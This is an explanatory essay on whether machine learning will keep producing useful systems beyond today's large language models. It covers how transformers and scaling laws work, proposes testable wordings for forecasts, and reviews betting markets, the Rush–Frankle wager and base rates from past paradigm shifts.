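# Whether machine learning will produce useful systems beyond today's large language models

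## What large language models are and how they learn

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then tune with feedback and reinforcement learning. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Current LLMs also take images as input and operate other software.

Researchers disagree about how far LLMs can go. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling them up will not by itself produce human-level AI. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, presents his view alongside those of several other sceptics. The programmer who writes as antirez thinks LLMs might reach that level without any fundamentally new method. Even if LeCun is right, that would not settle whether machine learning will keep producing useful systems. That question is hard even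 to state without knowing which parts of today's systems are specific to LLMs and which are common to machine learning in general.

### Machine learning, neural networks and transformers

Machine learning builds programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. In the 1970s, as Transformer recounts, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. A machine-learning program for the same job would start from patients' records and diagnoses, and adjust itself until its outputs matched the diagnoses.

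A neural network is a kind of machine-learning program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, in whatever direction makes the output less wrong. Weights make up nearly all of a model's "parameters", and people usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters. Deep learning means using networks with many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose early layers detect edges and whose later layers combine them into faces. The network learns to detect edges during training, without anyone programming it to do so.

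The transformer is a type of deep network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Nearly all LLMs are transformers trained mainly on text, but some systems that recognise images or speech also use transformers. Much of machine learning involves systems other than LLMs, including image generators, robot controllers, predictors of protein structure and the driving software in Waymo's cars.

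### Predicting the next token

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the other weights. It then uses the vectors for the text so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

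Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the training signal with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "I really like" a model gives "it" a probability of 0.30, "you" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.20, and spreads the remaining 0.25 over the rest of the vocabulary. Since the next token in the text is "chocolate", the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.40 the loss would have been about 0.92, and at a probability of 1 it would have been zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the model would give "chocolate" a slightly higher probability next time.

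The same calculation applies to every token. If the model assigned "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I" (a loss of 3.00) and "like" a probability of 0.25 after "I really" (a loss of 1.39), the average loss over the three predictions is about 2.00. Researchers call this average the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, which is about 7.4 here. This means the predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven or eight equally likely tokens.

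Pretraining repeats this exercise on an enormous body of text, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token is always the answer. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes it as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his post included the company's own loss figures on a held-out sample of its code, a rare disclosure. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the recent models below 0.8, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40%, and then to above 45%. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that such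 scores depend on the data and on how a developer cuts text into tokens, which makes them a poor way to compare companies' models.

### Attention and its cost

Good prediction depends on relating words that are far apart. After "The keys that Maria left on the kitchen table", the likely next word is "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys", seven words before "table". Attention is the operation that lets the computation at "table" use information from "keys" directly.

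For each token the network computes three vectors: a query, which encodes what kind of information would help at this position; a key, which encodes what kind of information the token has to offer; and a value, which carries the information itself. It then multiplies one token's query with the key of every token up to that point, and a large product marks a good match. A function called softmax converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

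Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of the query and key vectors. The division by √dₖ is there because products of long vectors tend to be large, and softmax on very large scores puts almost all the weight on one token, which leaves training with almost no slope to follow. A mask also sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, since otherwise the answer would leak into the prediction.

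Each layer of Vaswani and colleagues' model ran eight attention operations in parallel, then used a small network to process each token separately. The model stacked six of these layers, and today's LLMs stack many more.

The matrix QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens. For each attention operation in each layer, a text of 1,000 tokens needs a million scores, and a text of 10,000 tokens needs 100 million. Attention is called quadratic because the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. The mask makes about half the scores unnecessary, but the growth is still quadratic. Computation in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the text's length, so the total rises less steeply. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) gives a transformer's computation as n²d + nd², where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the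 vectors. With d at 512, as in the 2017 base model, going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 multiplies the computation by about 70. This figure is rough because the formula leaves out constant factors.

Developers accept that a transformer's computation grows with the square of the text's length because the design has advantages over the recurrent network, the earlier standard for text. A recurrent network carries a running summary from each token to the next, so 1,000 tokens take 1,000 sequential steps, and information from the first token has to be preserved through all of them. A transformer connects any two tokens in a single step and processes all positions of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel. Several newer designs try to keep that parallelism while avoiding the quadratic growth in computation.

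### From base model to working assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. If given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and makes similar outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards are based on people's judgements of which answers are better.

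Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces those judgements with a program. For a coding task that comes with tests, the model produces many attempts, the program runs the tests on each, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The same approach works in mathematics when software can check an answer or a proof. antirez concludes that the amount of human text no longer limits what scaling can do. His example is speeding up an existing program, a task with a clear score that could keep improving for a very long time. His argument applies only where there are tasks a program can check. Transformer reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations with no clear right move, and that most of what they know still comes from pretraining.

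RLVR also made long chains of thought effective. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model generates before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and answered with the coffee bean. Each token a model generates becomes input for the next, so a longer chain lets it do more computation on the problem and keep a written record of partial results.

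antirez flatly rejects some people's view that chains of thought turned LLMs into something else. He argues that the architecture is the same, the target is still the next token, and the chain is generated one token at a time. He seems clearly right about the architecture. The target is less clear-cut, because reinforcement learning rewards a whole answer, whereas pretraining rewards matching existing text.

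Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of this, a limitation that Pachocki concedes, according to Mint's *Explained*. thezvi finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

To use tools, a model also needs software around it, which developers call a harness or scaffolding. The model generates a command in an agreed format, such as a web search or a piece of code. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A system that repeats this loop to pursue a goal is an agent.

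The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Such a model retains what a user tells it only while the information remains in the text it is processing or in notes that the harness saves and feeds back. Developers can change the weights by training the model again and releasing an update.

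### Compute and scaling laws

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training the larger model of Vaswani and colleagues took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and three and a half days on eight chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute rises with both the number of weights and the number of tokens, so a developer with a bigger budget can train a larger network, use more text, or do both.

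A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives a model's loss as a function of compute, data or size. Researchers train a series of smaller models, plot the loss of each, and extend the curve to a model they have not yet built. Jared Kaplan and others published the best-known early curves for language models in 2020, and Hoffmann and others revised them in 2022. A common form is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C the compute, E a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α constants that come from the fit. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap above the floor by a fifth. A thousandfold increase then leaves 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the gap, about half. Equal improvements therefore require multiplying the compute each time, which is why budgets have grown as they have.

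In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the curve predicts only loss, and particular abilities are much harder to predict from loss. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, so a flattening curve could mean that the method is close to its limit or that little in the text remains to be predicted.

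OpenAI's published figures plot loss against date, so they are not a scaling law. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A plot against date cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms, and Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP.

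### What laboratories disclose and what their systems do

In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer's layer sizes, training schedule and hardware. The leading laboratories no longer publish their architectures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that they usually treat pretraining metrics of the kind OpenAI released as closely guarded trade secrets. The view that the best closed models are still transformers therefore rests partly on inference from older publications and from models whose designs are public. Some public designs no longer use full attention in every layer. Fichtl and colleagues describe Kimi Linear, which has three layers of a mechanism that needs less computation for every layer of full attention. A closed laboratory could make a similar change without outsiders noticing.

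The systems of late 2026 differ greatly from the chatbots of 2023. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts up to a million tokens of text and images and reasons before every answer, and Anthropic reports that it scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. OpenAI says that one of its models began to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to its large reasoning models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April and November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that bear on AI research are also getting harder to measure. But the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that,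 on messy real work, the systems manage far shorter tasks than extrapolations from benchmarks suggest.

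## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

People who predict "progress beyond LLMs" may mean any of three things. The coexistence claim is that machine learning other than LLMs does useful work that LLMs do not do, and will continue to. The replacement claim is that some other method will outperform LLMs at the general work they do now, such as writing, coding and answering questions. The necessity claim is that building a system with human-level general ability will require a method other than LLMs.

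The three claims are largely independent. Coexistence is already true, since Waymo's software drives cars and other networks predict the structure of proteins, and it could stay true even if LLMs improve for another twenty years. Replacement could happen without necessity, because a cheaper method could take over even if LLMs would eventually have reached human level. Necessity could also be true without replacement ever happening, if nobody finds the missing method.

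People often use evidence for one claim to support a different one. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, expects something to succeed the transformer, and cites a proof that the computation attention requires must grow with the square of the text's length unless a foundational conjecture in complexity theory is false. He adds that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 320 gigabytes of memory just to store its keys and values for a million tokens. These are good reasons to want a replacement, but they don't show that one exists or that it would keep the abilities that attention provides. People can also mistake evidence against one claim for evidence against another. When an LLM solves a hard problem in mathematics, that is evidence against the claim that other methods are necessary, but it has almost no bearing on whether other methods will run robots.

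The necessity claim has its own market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions written by users and the price serves as a probability. *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Traders put 7% on transformers getting there without a further breakthrough, 50% on breakthroughs that add to transformers, 38% on a change of paradigm and 5% on a different kind of large model. With only nine traders, these figures are very weak evidence, but the options usefully separate adding to transformers from replacing them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, such as continual learning or better memory, but he expects large models to be a key component of AGI and rejects the view that LLMs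 are a dead end. Quoting only his remark about breakthroughs would wrongly suggest that he agrees with LeCun.

### How far a system can depart from an LLM

A machine-learning method consists of an architecture, a training objective and data. A developer can change the architecture and still train the model to predict the next token of text. Changing the objective takes a system further from today's large language models. In diffusion, for instance, a network learns to remove noise that its developers have added to examples, and then generates new examples by starting from pure noise. Developers can also change the data from text to video, sensor readings or records of actions. Machine-learning systems with no neural network are the furthest from today's models. A system can combine several of these changes, so this ordering is only rough.

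| System | Architecture | Objective | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 operating a computer | Unpublished, probably a transformer | Next token, then reinforcement learning | Text and images |
| Kimi K3 | Hybrid of full and linear attention | Next token, then reinforcement learning | Text and images |
| Imagen, Google's 2022 image generator | Language model plus an image network | Removing noise | Captioned images |
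| Waymo's driving software | Several neural networks | Predicting traffic and planning a path | Cameras, lidar, radar |
| XGBoost | Many small decision trees, no neural network | Reducing error on labelled examples | Tables of figures |

XGBoost is clearly not an LLM. An agent built on Claude is nearly as easy to classify, because the harness is ordinary software and the model inside is an LLM. It is harder to decide which component of an agent to credit for a result. If an LLM calls a protein-structure predictor, the LLM chooses the tool, but another method predicts the structure. A reasonable test is to remove each component in turn and see whether the work still gets done.

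Imagen and Waymo's cars are disputed because they can contain language models. Imagen uses one, called T5, to encode the user's description. Waymo has built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on Google's Gemini, and a car that ran on it would be much closer to an LLM than the table suggests.

Kimi K3 is the hardest model to classify. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, lists Kimi Delta Attention as one of two changes to the design. It is a form of linear attention, which compresses the text so far into a fixed-size block of numbers and updates that block at each token, so the computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* classes the model as a hybrid, with full attention in every fourth layer up to the 92nd and again in the 93rd. Other reviewers simply call it a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each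 token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks.

Careful definitions do not remove the difficulty. Under Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model is a transformer if attention does more than half of the work of moving information between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, so K3 qualifies easily. But recurrence does not count, and K3's linear layers keep a fixed-size summary that they update token by token, much like a recurrent network. Classing those layers as recurrent would leave attention in only about a quarter of K3's layers, and K3 would fail. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* has a longer definition that includes positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the text. K3 has no explicit positional encoding, as erogol points out, although the definition allows variations.

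Other models are hybrids like K3. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers 12 models of up to 397 billion parameters from four hybrid families. Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, much like K3. The smallest Zamba2 model has attention in only six of its 38 layer positions, and the rest use Mamba-2, a state-space design that carries a compressed state from token to token.

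All of these hybrids still count as LLMs for this forecast, because they learn first by predicting the next token of text. A new architecture could therefore replace the transformer without replacing LLMs.

### What counts as useful

In a testable forecast, a system counts as useful if it does some job measurably better than the best earlier tool. Better can mean fewer errors, lower cost, more speed or fewer injuries. Preferably, someone other than the developer should run the comparison.

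Investment is a poor substitute for evidence that a system is useful. Google spent about $2.7 billion in 2024 on a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, and in June 2026 he left to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). Both moves are evidence of what the two companies hope for. Manifold's *Will a lab train a >=1e26 FLOP state space model* has a clear threshold, which its author chose because a training run of that size would show laboratories making large bets. But a laboratory can use that much compute and still get a mediocre model.

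Demonstrations can also mislead. *Attention Is Not What You Need* (Chong, 2025) reports on language models of 13 to 18 million parameters that use no attention. Their perplexity was about 10 to 15% worse than that of transformers of the same size, which shows that the design can learn language at a tiny scale, though slightly less well than a transformer. The paper also reports a slightly higher score on a test of logical inference, 85.38% against 85.11%, but in that test the new component was added on top of DistilBERT, which is itself a transformer.

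DeepSeek's sparse attention comes much closer to the standard. A small "indexer" scores which earlier tokens matter, and the model runs the full attention computation only on those. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* reports that, by DeepSeek's own account, the loss in quality was small and the reduced computation let it roughly halve its prices. The article also covers Subquadratic, a Miami company that announced "a new class" of LLM and later conceded that it had not trained the model from scratch. The data firm Appen nonetheless measured near-perfect retrieval from texts of six and 12 million tokens. So Subquadratic's model may well be useful without differing much from existing LLMs.

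A real benefit can also be narrow. Ai2, a research institute, found that its Olmo Hybrid predicts nouns, verbs and adjectives better than a transformer does, but has almost no advantage on words that repeat earlier text. In July 2026, Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development leaderboard, which the State of AI Report (2026) rightly treats as a lead on one task, not an overall lead. K3 is also a very large model, so its lead may not be due to linear attention.

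### The Rush–Frankle wager

The best-known bet on this subject dates from March 2022. The computer scientist Jonathan Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet against it. There is no public sign that they settled the bet early.

Rush had become interested in S4, a state-space model that was doing well on several tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded that nothing important had changed. By October 2022, when he spoke to Potts (2022) in *Podcast episode*, he expected to lose the wager. He argued that very large training runs need years of planning, so developers avoid risky design changes. Chipmakers then build hardware around the transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to explore. He called the wager as much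 a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing. That seems right, because a better architecture could exist in 2027 and Rush could still lose if nobody had paid to scale it up.

The wager's wording doesn't list benchmarks or define "Transformer-like". A trader on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which follows the wager, asked Rush about mixtures of experts and reported that they count as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but neither bettor gave a ruling. When Potts raised diffusion, Rush was unsure how to treat a model with transformer blocks and a diffusion objective, and said he would have to talk to Frankle. The wager's web page offers no later clarification, since Ecosyste.ms' *transformers-bet* dates its last change to 3 March 2022, the day after Rush created it.

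Unpublished architectures make this worse, and none of the ways other questions handle them is satisfactory. Manifold's question about the first AGI falls back on how the developer markets the model, which leaves the decision to the developer's marketing department. The question about the best multimodal model of 2027 stays open until somebody reveals the architecture, which may never happen. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves to no only if the leading design differs from transformers as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and any case too close to call counts as a transformer.

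Forecasters have put very different odds on the wager. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98% in October 2025, based on probabilities submitted by 19 users. It had stood at 72% a year earlier, five months after will_aldred and elifland posted the question, and at 90% at another point in 2025. On Manifold, where users trade instead of submitting probabilities, the price was 56% in August 2025 and only 64% by April 2026.

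"Transformer models" on Metaculus is narrower than "Transformer-like" on Manifold, so the difference in wording should give Metaculus the lower number, not the higher one. Uncertainty about how borderline cases will be resolved could explain part of the gap. To explain all of it, Manifold's traders would need to see about a 34% chance that a hybrid or other ambiguous model takes the lead and the judge then rules that it doesn't count. That seems far too high, given how loose the phrase "Transformer-like" is.

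Neglect probably explains much of the rest. A trader who was 98% sure in April could have paid 64 for a contract worth 100 at the end of the year, a return of 56%, but few bothered to do so with play money. The two sites nearly agreed on similar questions that were close to their deadlines. Manifold's question with the blunt rule was at 97% in December 2025, and Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), due the same month, reached 94%. Those questions had less time left for surprises, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the higher number looks like the better forecast of the wager, and Frankle will very probably win. His win would show that the transformer lasted, but not whether LLMs are close to a limit or whether other kinds of machine learning are doing useful work.

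### The "next paradigm" and other loose questions

Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* is vaguer, as its author admits. Its example of a new paradigm is the step from next-token prediction to OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models. The next one must be a significant advance and "different in some way". A larger context window would not count, but a "near-infinite" one would. So would an autonomous agent API, which would let other programs call an agent.

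In July 2025 three traders had together put the probability of such a release by the end of 2026 at about 75%. This is compatible with 98% on the transformer, because an agent built on an ordinary LLM could satisfy the first question without affecting the second. Agents that operate computers are now on sale, but Manifold's staff have no threshold for deciding whether they count. A lenient judge could say that the paradigm has arrived, while a strict one could say that these are the same models with better software around them.

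Adding conditions does not help unless each has a measurable threshold. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires a model that differs meaningfully from a standard transformer, is significantly better in some important respect, and is generally on par at most tasks. The price was 28% in May 2026. One trader, apparently an AI agent, put the chance at 95% on a strict reading, because the state-space model Mamba-3 had matched transformers on standard benchmarks. Another trader bet against the first and told it to check the criteria again. They disagreed about what "on par" means. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, at 15% in April 2026, has a similar weakness because it defines dominance by benchmark scores, use in products and adoption by laboratories, which could favour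 different architectures.

### A wording for each claim

The numbers in the wordings below are choices. A forecaster can change them, provided that this happens before the evidence comes in.

For coexistence, the question has to concern new systems, since the old ones already settle the present-tense version:

> By 31 December 2029, will at least two of four fields (driving, weather forecasting, robotic handling of objects and protein design) have a system that entered use after 1 January 2027 and makes at least 20% fewer errors than both the best tool of 2026 and the best LLM-based system then available?

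The system must keep its advantage when testers remove any LLM inside it. Each side chooses one judge, those two choose a third, and the panel may use only trials that the developer did not run. A field with no such trial counts as a no. To test the claim for the case where LLM progress stalls, the forecaster should also define a stall in advance and void the question if none occurs.

For replacement, the threshold should concern the training objective, so that nobody has to argue about hybrids:

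> On 31 December 2030, will one model rank first on both Arena's overall text leaderboard and Artificial Analysis's index, having used less than half of its pretraining compute to predict the next token of text?

Both sides name the judge in advance, a single engineer with no stake in any laboratory who may inspect the training records in confidence. If the developer refuses access for six months, the answer is no. That rule favours LLMs, and forecasters should allow for it in their odds. A forecast about the transformer itself needs a separate question about the share of layers with full attention. That share is already down to about a quarter in K3, so the threshold would have to be lower.

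The necessity claim is the awkward one, because a forecaster can refute it but never quite confirm it. If an LLM reaches human level, the claim is false. If some other method gets there first, LLMs might still have made it later. The practical course is to ask about the refutation:

> By 31 December 2035, will an LLM that can use tools but relies on no other learned method for its reasoning match the median professional on at least 90% of 500 paid desk-work projects?

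An independent testing body keeps the projects secret, and professionals from each field grade the results without knowing who or what produced them. If LLMs pass the test by 2035, the claim that another method is necessary is false. Failure would show only that LLMs could not pass by that date, unless another method had passed the same test while LLMs with as much compute were still failing it, which would support the claim.

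## Estimating from past changes of method when the next may come

Each of those questions has a deadline, so answering one requires some idea of how often methods in machine learning change. One way to estimate this is to date the past changes and extrapolate. The result is a base rate, an estimate based on how often similar things happened before rather than on the particulars of the present case.

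The argument for estimating from past changes of method has three premises. Brains show that better ways of learning exist. Researchers have superseded every earlier method of AI. If LLMs stalled, the people who build and fund them would turn to alternatives. If these premises hold, a stall in LLMs would not mean that machine learning had stalled.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes most of this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a reply to people who see no reason to worry about AI because AGI would need a "new paradigm". He accepts for the sake of argument that it would, and asks how long one would take to arrive. His conclusion is about AGI, but the same steps apply to useful machine learning that falls well short of AGI.

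### What brains show

Alexander briefly argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, because the human brain is a neural network and has general intelligence.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, bases his argument on the human brain. He thinks the cortex, its folded outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections and repeats across some 100 million similar units. The design has to be compact because it fits in the genome, and it had little time to change after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same design invented farming, science and rockets, which evolution could not have prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that there is a general learning algorithm that nobody has yet written down.

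This is good evidence that such a method is possible, but almost no evidence about when anyone will find it. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before they built aircraft. The coexistence claim also doesn't need so strong a premise, because a system can forecast the weather better than any earlier tool without learning the way a brain does.

### From the perceptron to the transformer

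Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron was a neural network with one layer of adjustable weights. It learned from examples to sort simple patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such a network could not learn some basic distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but researchers had no widely used way to train them until 1986, when backpropagation became popular. Backpropagation calculates, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to an error, so that training can correct all the weights.

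Most of the field was meanwhile working on symbolic AI, in which a program applies logical rules to explicit symbols, for instance to prove a theorem or plan a route. Expert systems, such as a 1970s program for recognising bacterial infections, added large stores of specialist knowledge. They were expensive to write and failed easily outside their speciality. In the 1990s and 2000s statistical learning took over. Its programs fitted probabilities and boundaries between categories to data, usually with features a person had chosen, such as the words that tend to appear in spam. Deep learning, from about 2010, let the network learn the features as well. The transformer, introduced in 2017, was a new design within deep learning.

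*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) divides this history into four paradigms: symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems, statistical machine learning and deep neural networks. People hailed each as the start of a new age, and each led to important applications. Newer methods eventually superseded the first three, building on their insights. The paper calls another shift "virtually inevitable" but says its timing and nature are far from certain.

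*Envisioning the Next AI Revolution Beyond Current Paradigms* (Gill, 2025) is a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, a body of American computer scientists. It lists moving research visions towards funding among the consortium's aims, and it ends with a case for sustained government support. That is a reason to be careful with the word "inevitable", though the history is not in dispute.

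Superseded methods lost their central place in research but often remained useful. Neural networks lost out to symbolic AI and later came back. Decision trees are much older than deep learning, and XGBoost still uses them on tabular data. This record supports the coexistence claim fairly well. For replacement, the only relevant evidence is changes in which method is central to research, and there have been very few of those.

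After roundtables with senior AI researchers in early 2025, Jensen and colleagues also offered six candidates for what comes next. They chose directions that were possible but not necessarily likely.

- Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit logic.
- Embodied AI learns by acting in the physical world.
- Neuromorphic AI runs on chips whose circuits imitate neurons.
- Quantum AI would use quantum computers for search and simulation.
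- Multi-agent AI divides work among specialised systems.
- Human-centred AI designs systems around collaboration with people.

Of the six candidates, only neuro-symbolic and embodied AI would clearly be new methods, with a new architecture, objective or kind of data. Neuromorphic and quantum AI are mainly about hardware, and the other two are about how to organise systems and people. Jensen and colleagues contrast multi-agent AI with LLMs, but one work they cite for it is Anthropic's account of its multi-agent research system, whose agents are LLMs. A forecaster who counted all six as possible successors would include some that could arrive without any change of method.

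### Whether a stall would start a search

Alexander expects that if scaling stopped producing better models, there would be "a few months of confusion" while the leading laboratories tried alternatives they already had. Scaling would then resume where it had stopped. He adds that new methods have let progress continue before, when an older method could no longer turn more computation into better results.

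This is the weakest of the three premises, and Alexander himself gives a counterexample. His May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record. Engineers went through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, and each took over when the one before reached its limits. Ramjets topped out at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic reason to develop anything better, and the record still stands. So a run of successful replacements can end because the next one isn't worth paying for.

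A change of method in neural networks can also take much longer than a few months. Seventeen years passed between Minsky and Papert's result and the spread of backpropagation. The comparison with today is imperfect, because the field was tiny then and computers were slow. But it shows that people can know exactly what is wrong with a method, and roughly what would fix it, and still take a long time to make the fix work.

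The premise also depends on somebody having developed the alternatives before the stall. Jensen and colleagues think that companies mostly exploit what already works, and that current methods grew out of decades of academic research that governments funded without knowing which approach would succeed. The number of half-developed ideas available today therefore matters, as does whether funding would survive a stall, which is discussed later.

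The cause of the stall would matter too. A shortage of good text would give a large advantage to methods that learn from less data, but a shortage of chips or electricity would hold back most alternatives as well. Several other architectures roughly match the transformer at moderate sizes without clearly beating it, which could mean that something they all share, such as the training data, sets the limit. In that case, changing the architecture alone would not restart progress.

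### Byrnes's version

Byrnes expects LLMs to fall short. He thinks their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which gives them a great deal quickly but limits them to roughly what humans already know. He doubts that reinforcement learning or better software around the model will raise that limit. As a contrast, he points to deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical language without having one around them, which he thinks an LLM that had never seen a grammatical sentence could not do.

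He therefore expects somebody to discover a different and fairly simple learning algorithm, and expects very fast progress after that. He guesses that getting from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything, would take at most 30 person-years of further research and between zero and two calendar years. A single consumer graphics card might be enough to train it. Alexander, by contrast, expects progress after a change of method to continue at about the old rate.

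The difference matters to a forecaster because on Byrnes's view there would be almost no warning. Alternatives to large language models would look unimpressive until shortly before one of them overtook everything else. The weakness of today's alternatives would therefore not count as evidence against his view, which makes it very hard to test in advance.

Byrnes's critics reply that any new method will first exist in a weaker form, which developers will combine with LLMs, so the change will appear as a shift in the slope of existing trends. They also point out that evolution proceeds by small steps, which suggests that each part of the brain's algorithm was useful alone. Byrnes answers that a weak version could do only what LLMs already do better, so it would attract little notice. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when somebody could have invented them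 years earlier, but he gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases.

The transformer's history fits the critics' account better. Researchers were already adding attention to recurrent networks before Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence. The first transformer was a somewhat better translation system, and general assistants based on transformers came years later. This is only one case, and Byrnes regards the transformer as the wrong kind of method, but it gives some reason to expect a successor to be visible for a while before it becomes the dominant method.

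### Lindy's law

Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate when the next change will come, applying the rule of thumb that a technology or idea will last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

The law follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the life of the method. Let a be the method's age and T the total time it will last. If the present is a random moment, the fraction of its life already over, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A change within the next t years means that T is at most a + t, and so that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The probability of this is 1 − a/(a + t), which simplifies to

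P(change within t years) = t / (a + t)

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the idea with geysers. If all you know about geysers is that one last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives a 60/70, or 86%, chance that it will erupt in the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

The transformer appeared in 2017, so it is nine years old in 2026. The chance of a change reaches 25% after three more years, a third of its age, and 50% after nine, equal to its age. Deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is 16 years old, so the chance reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after 16. He prints the results without the formula, but they match it. A worked example in the earlier essay also matches it, giving a trend that has lasted seven years a 22% chance (2/9) of ending within the next two.

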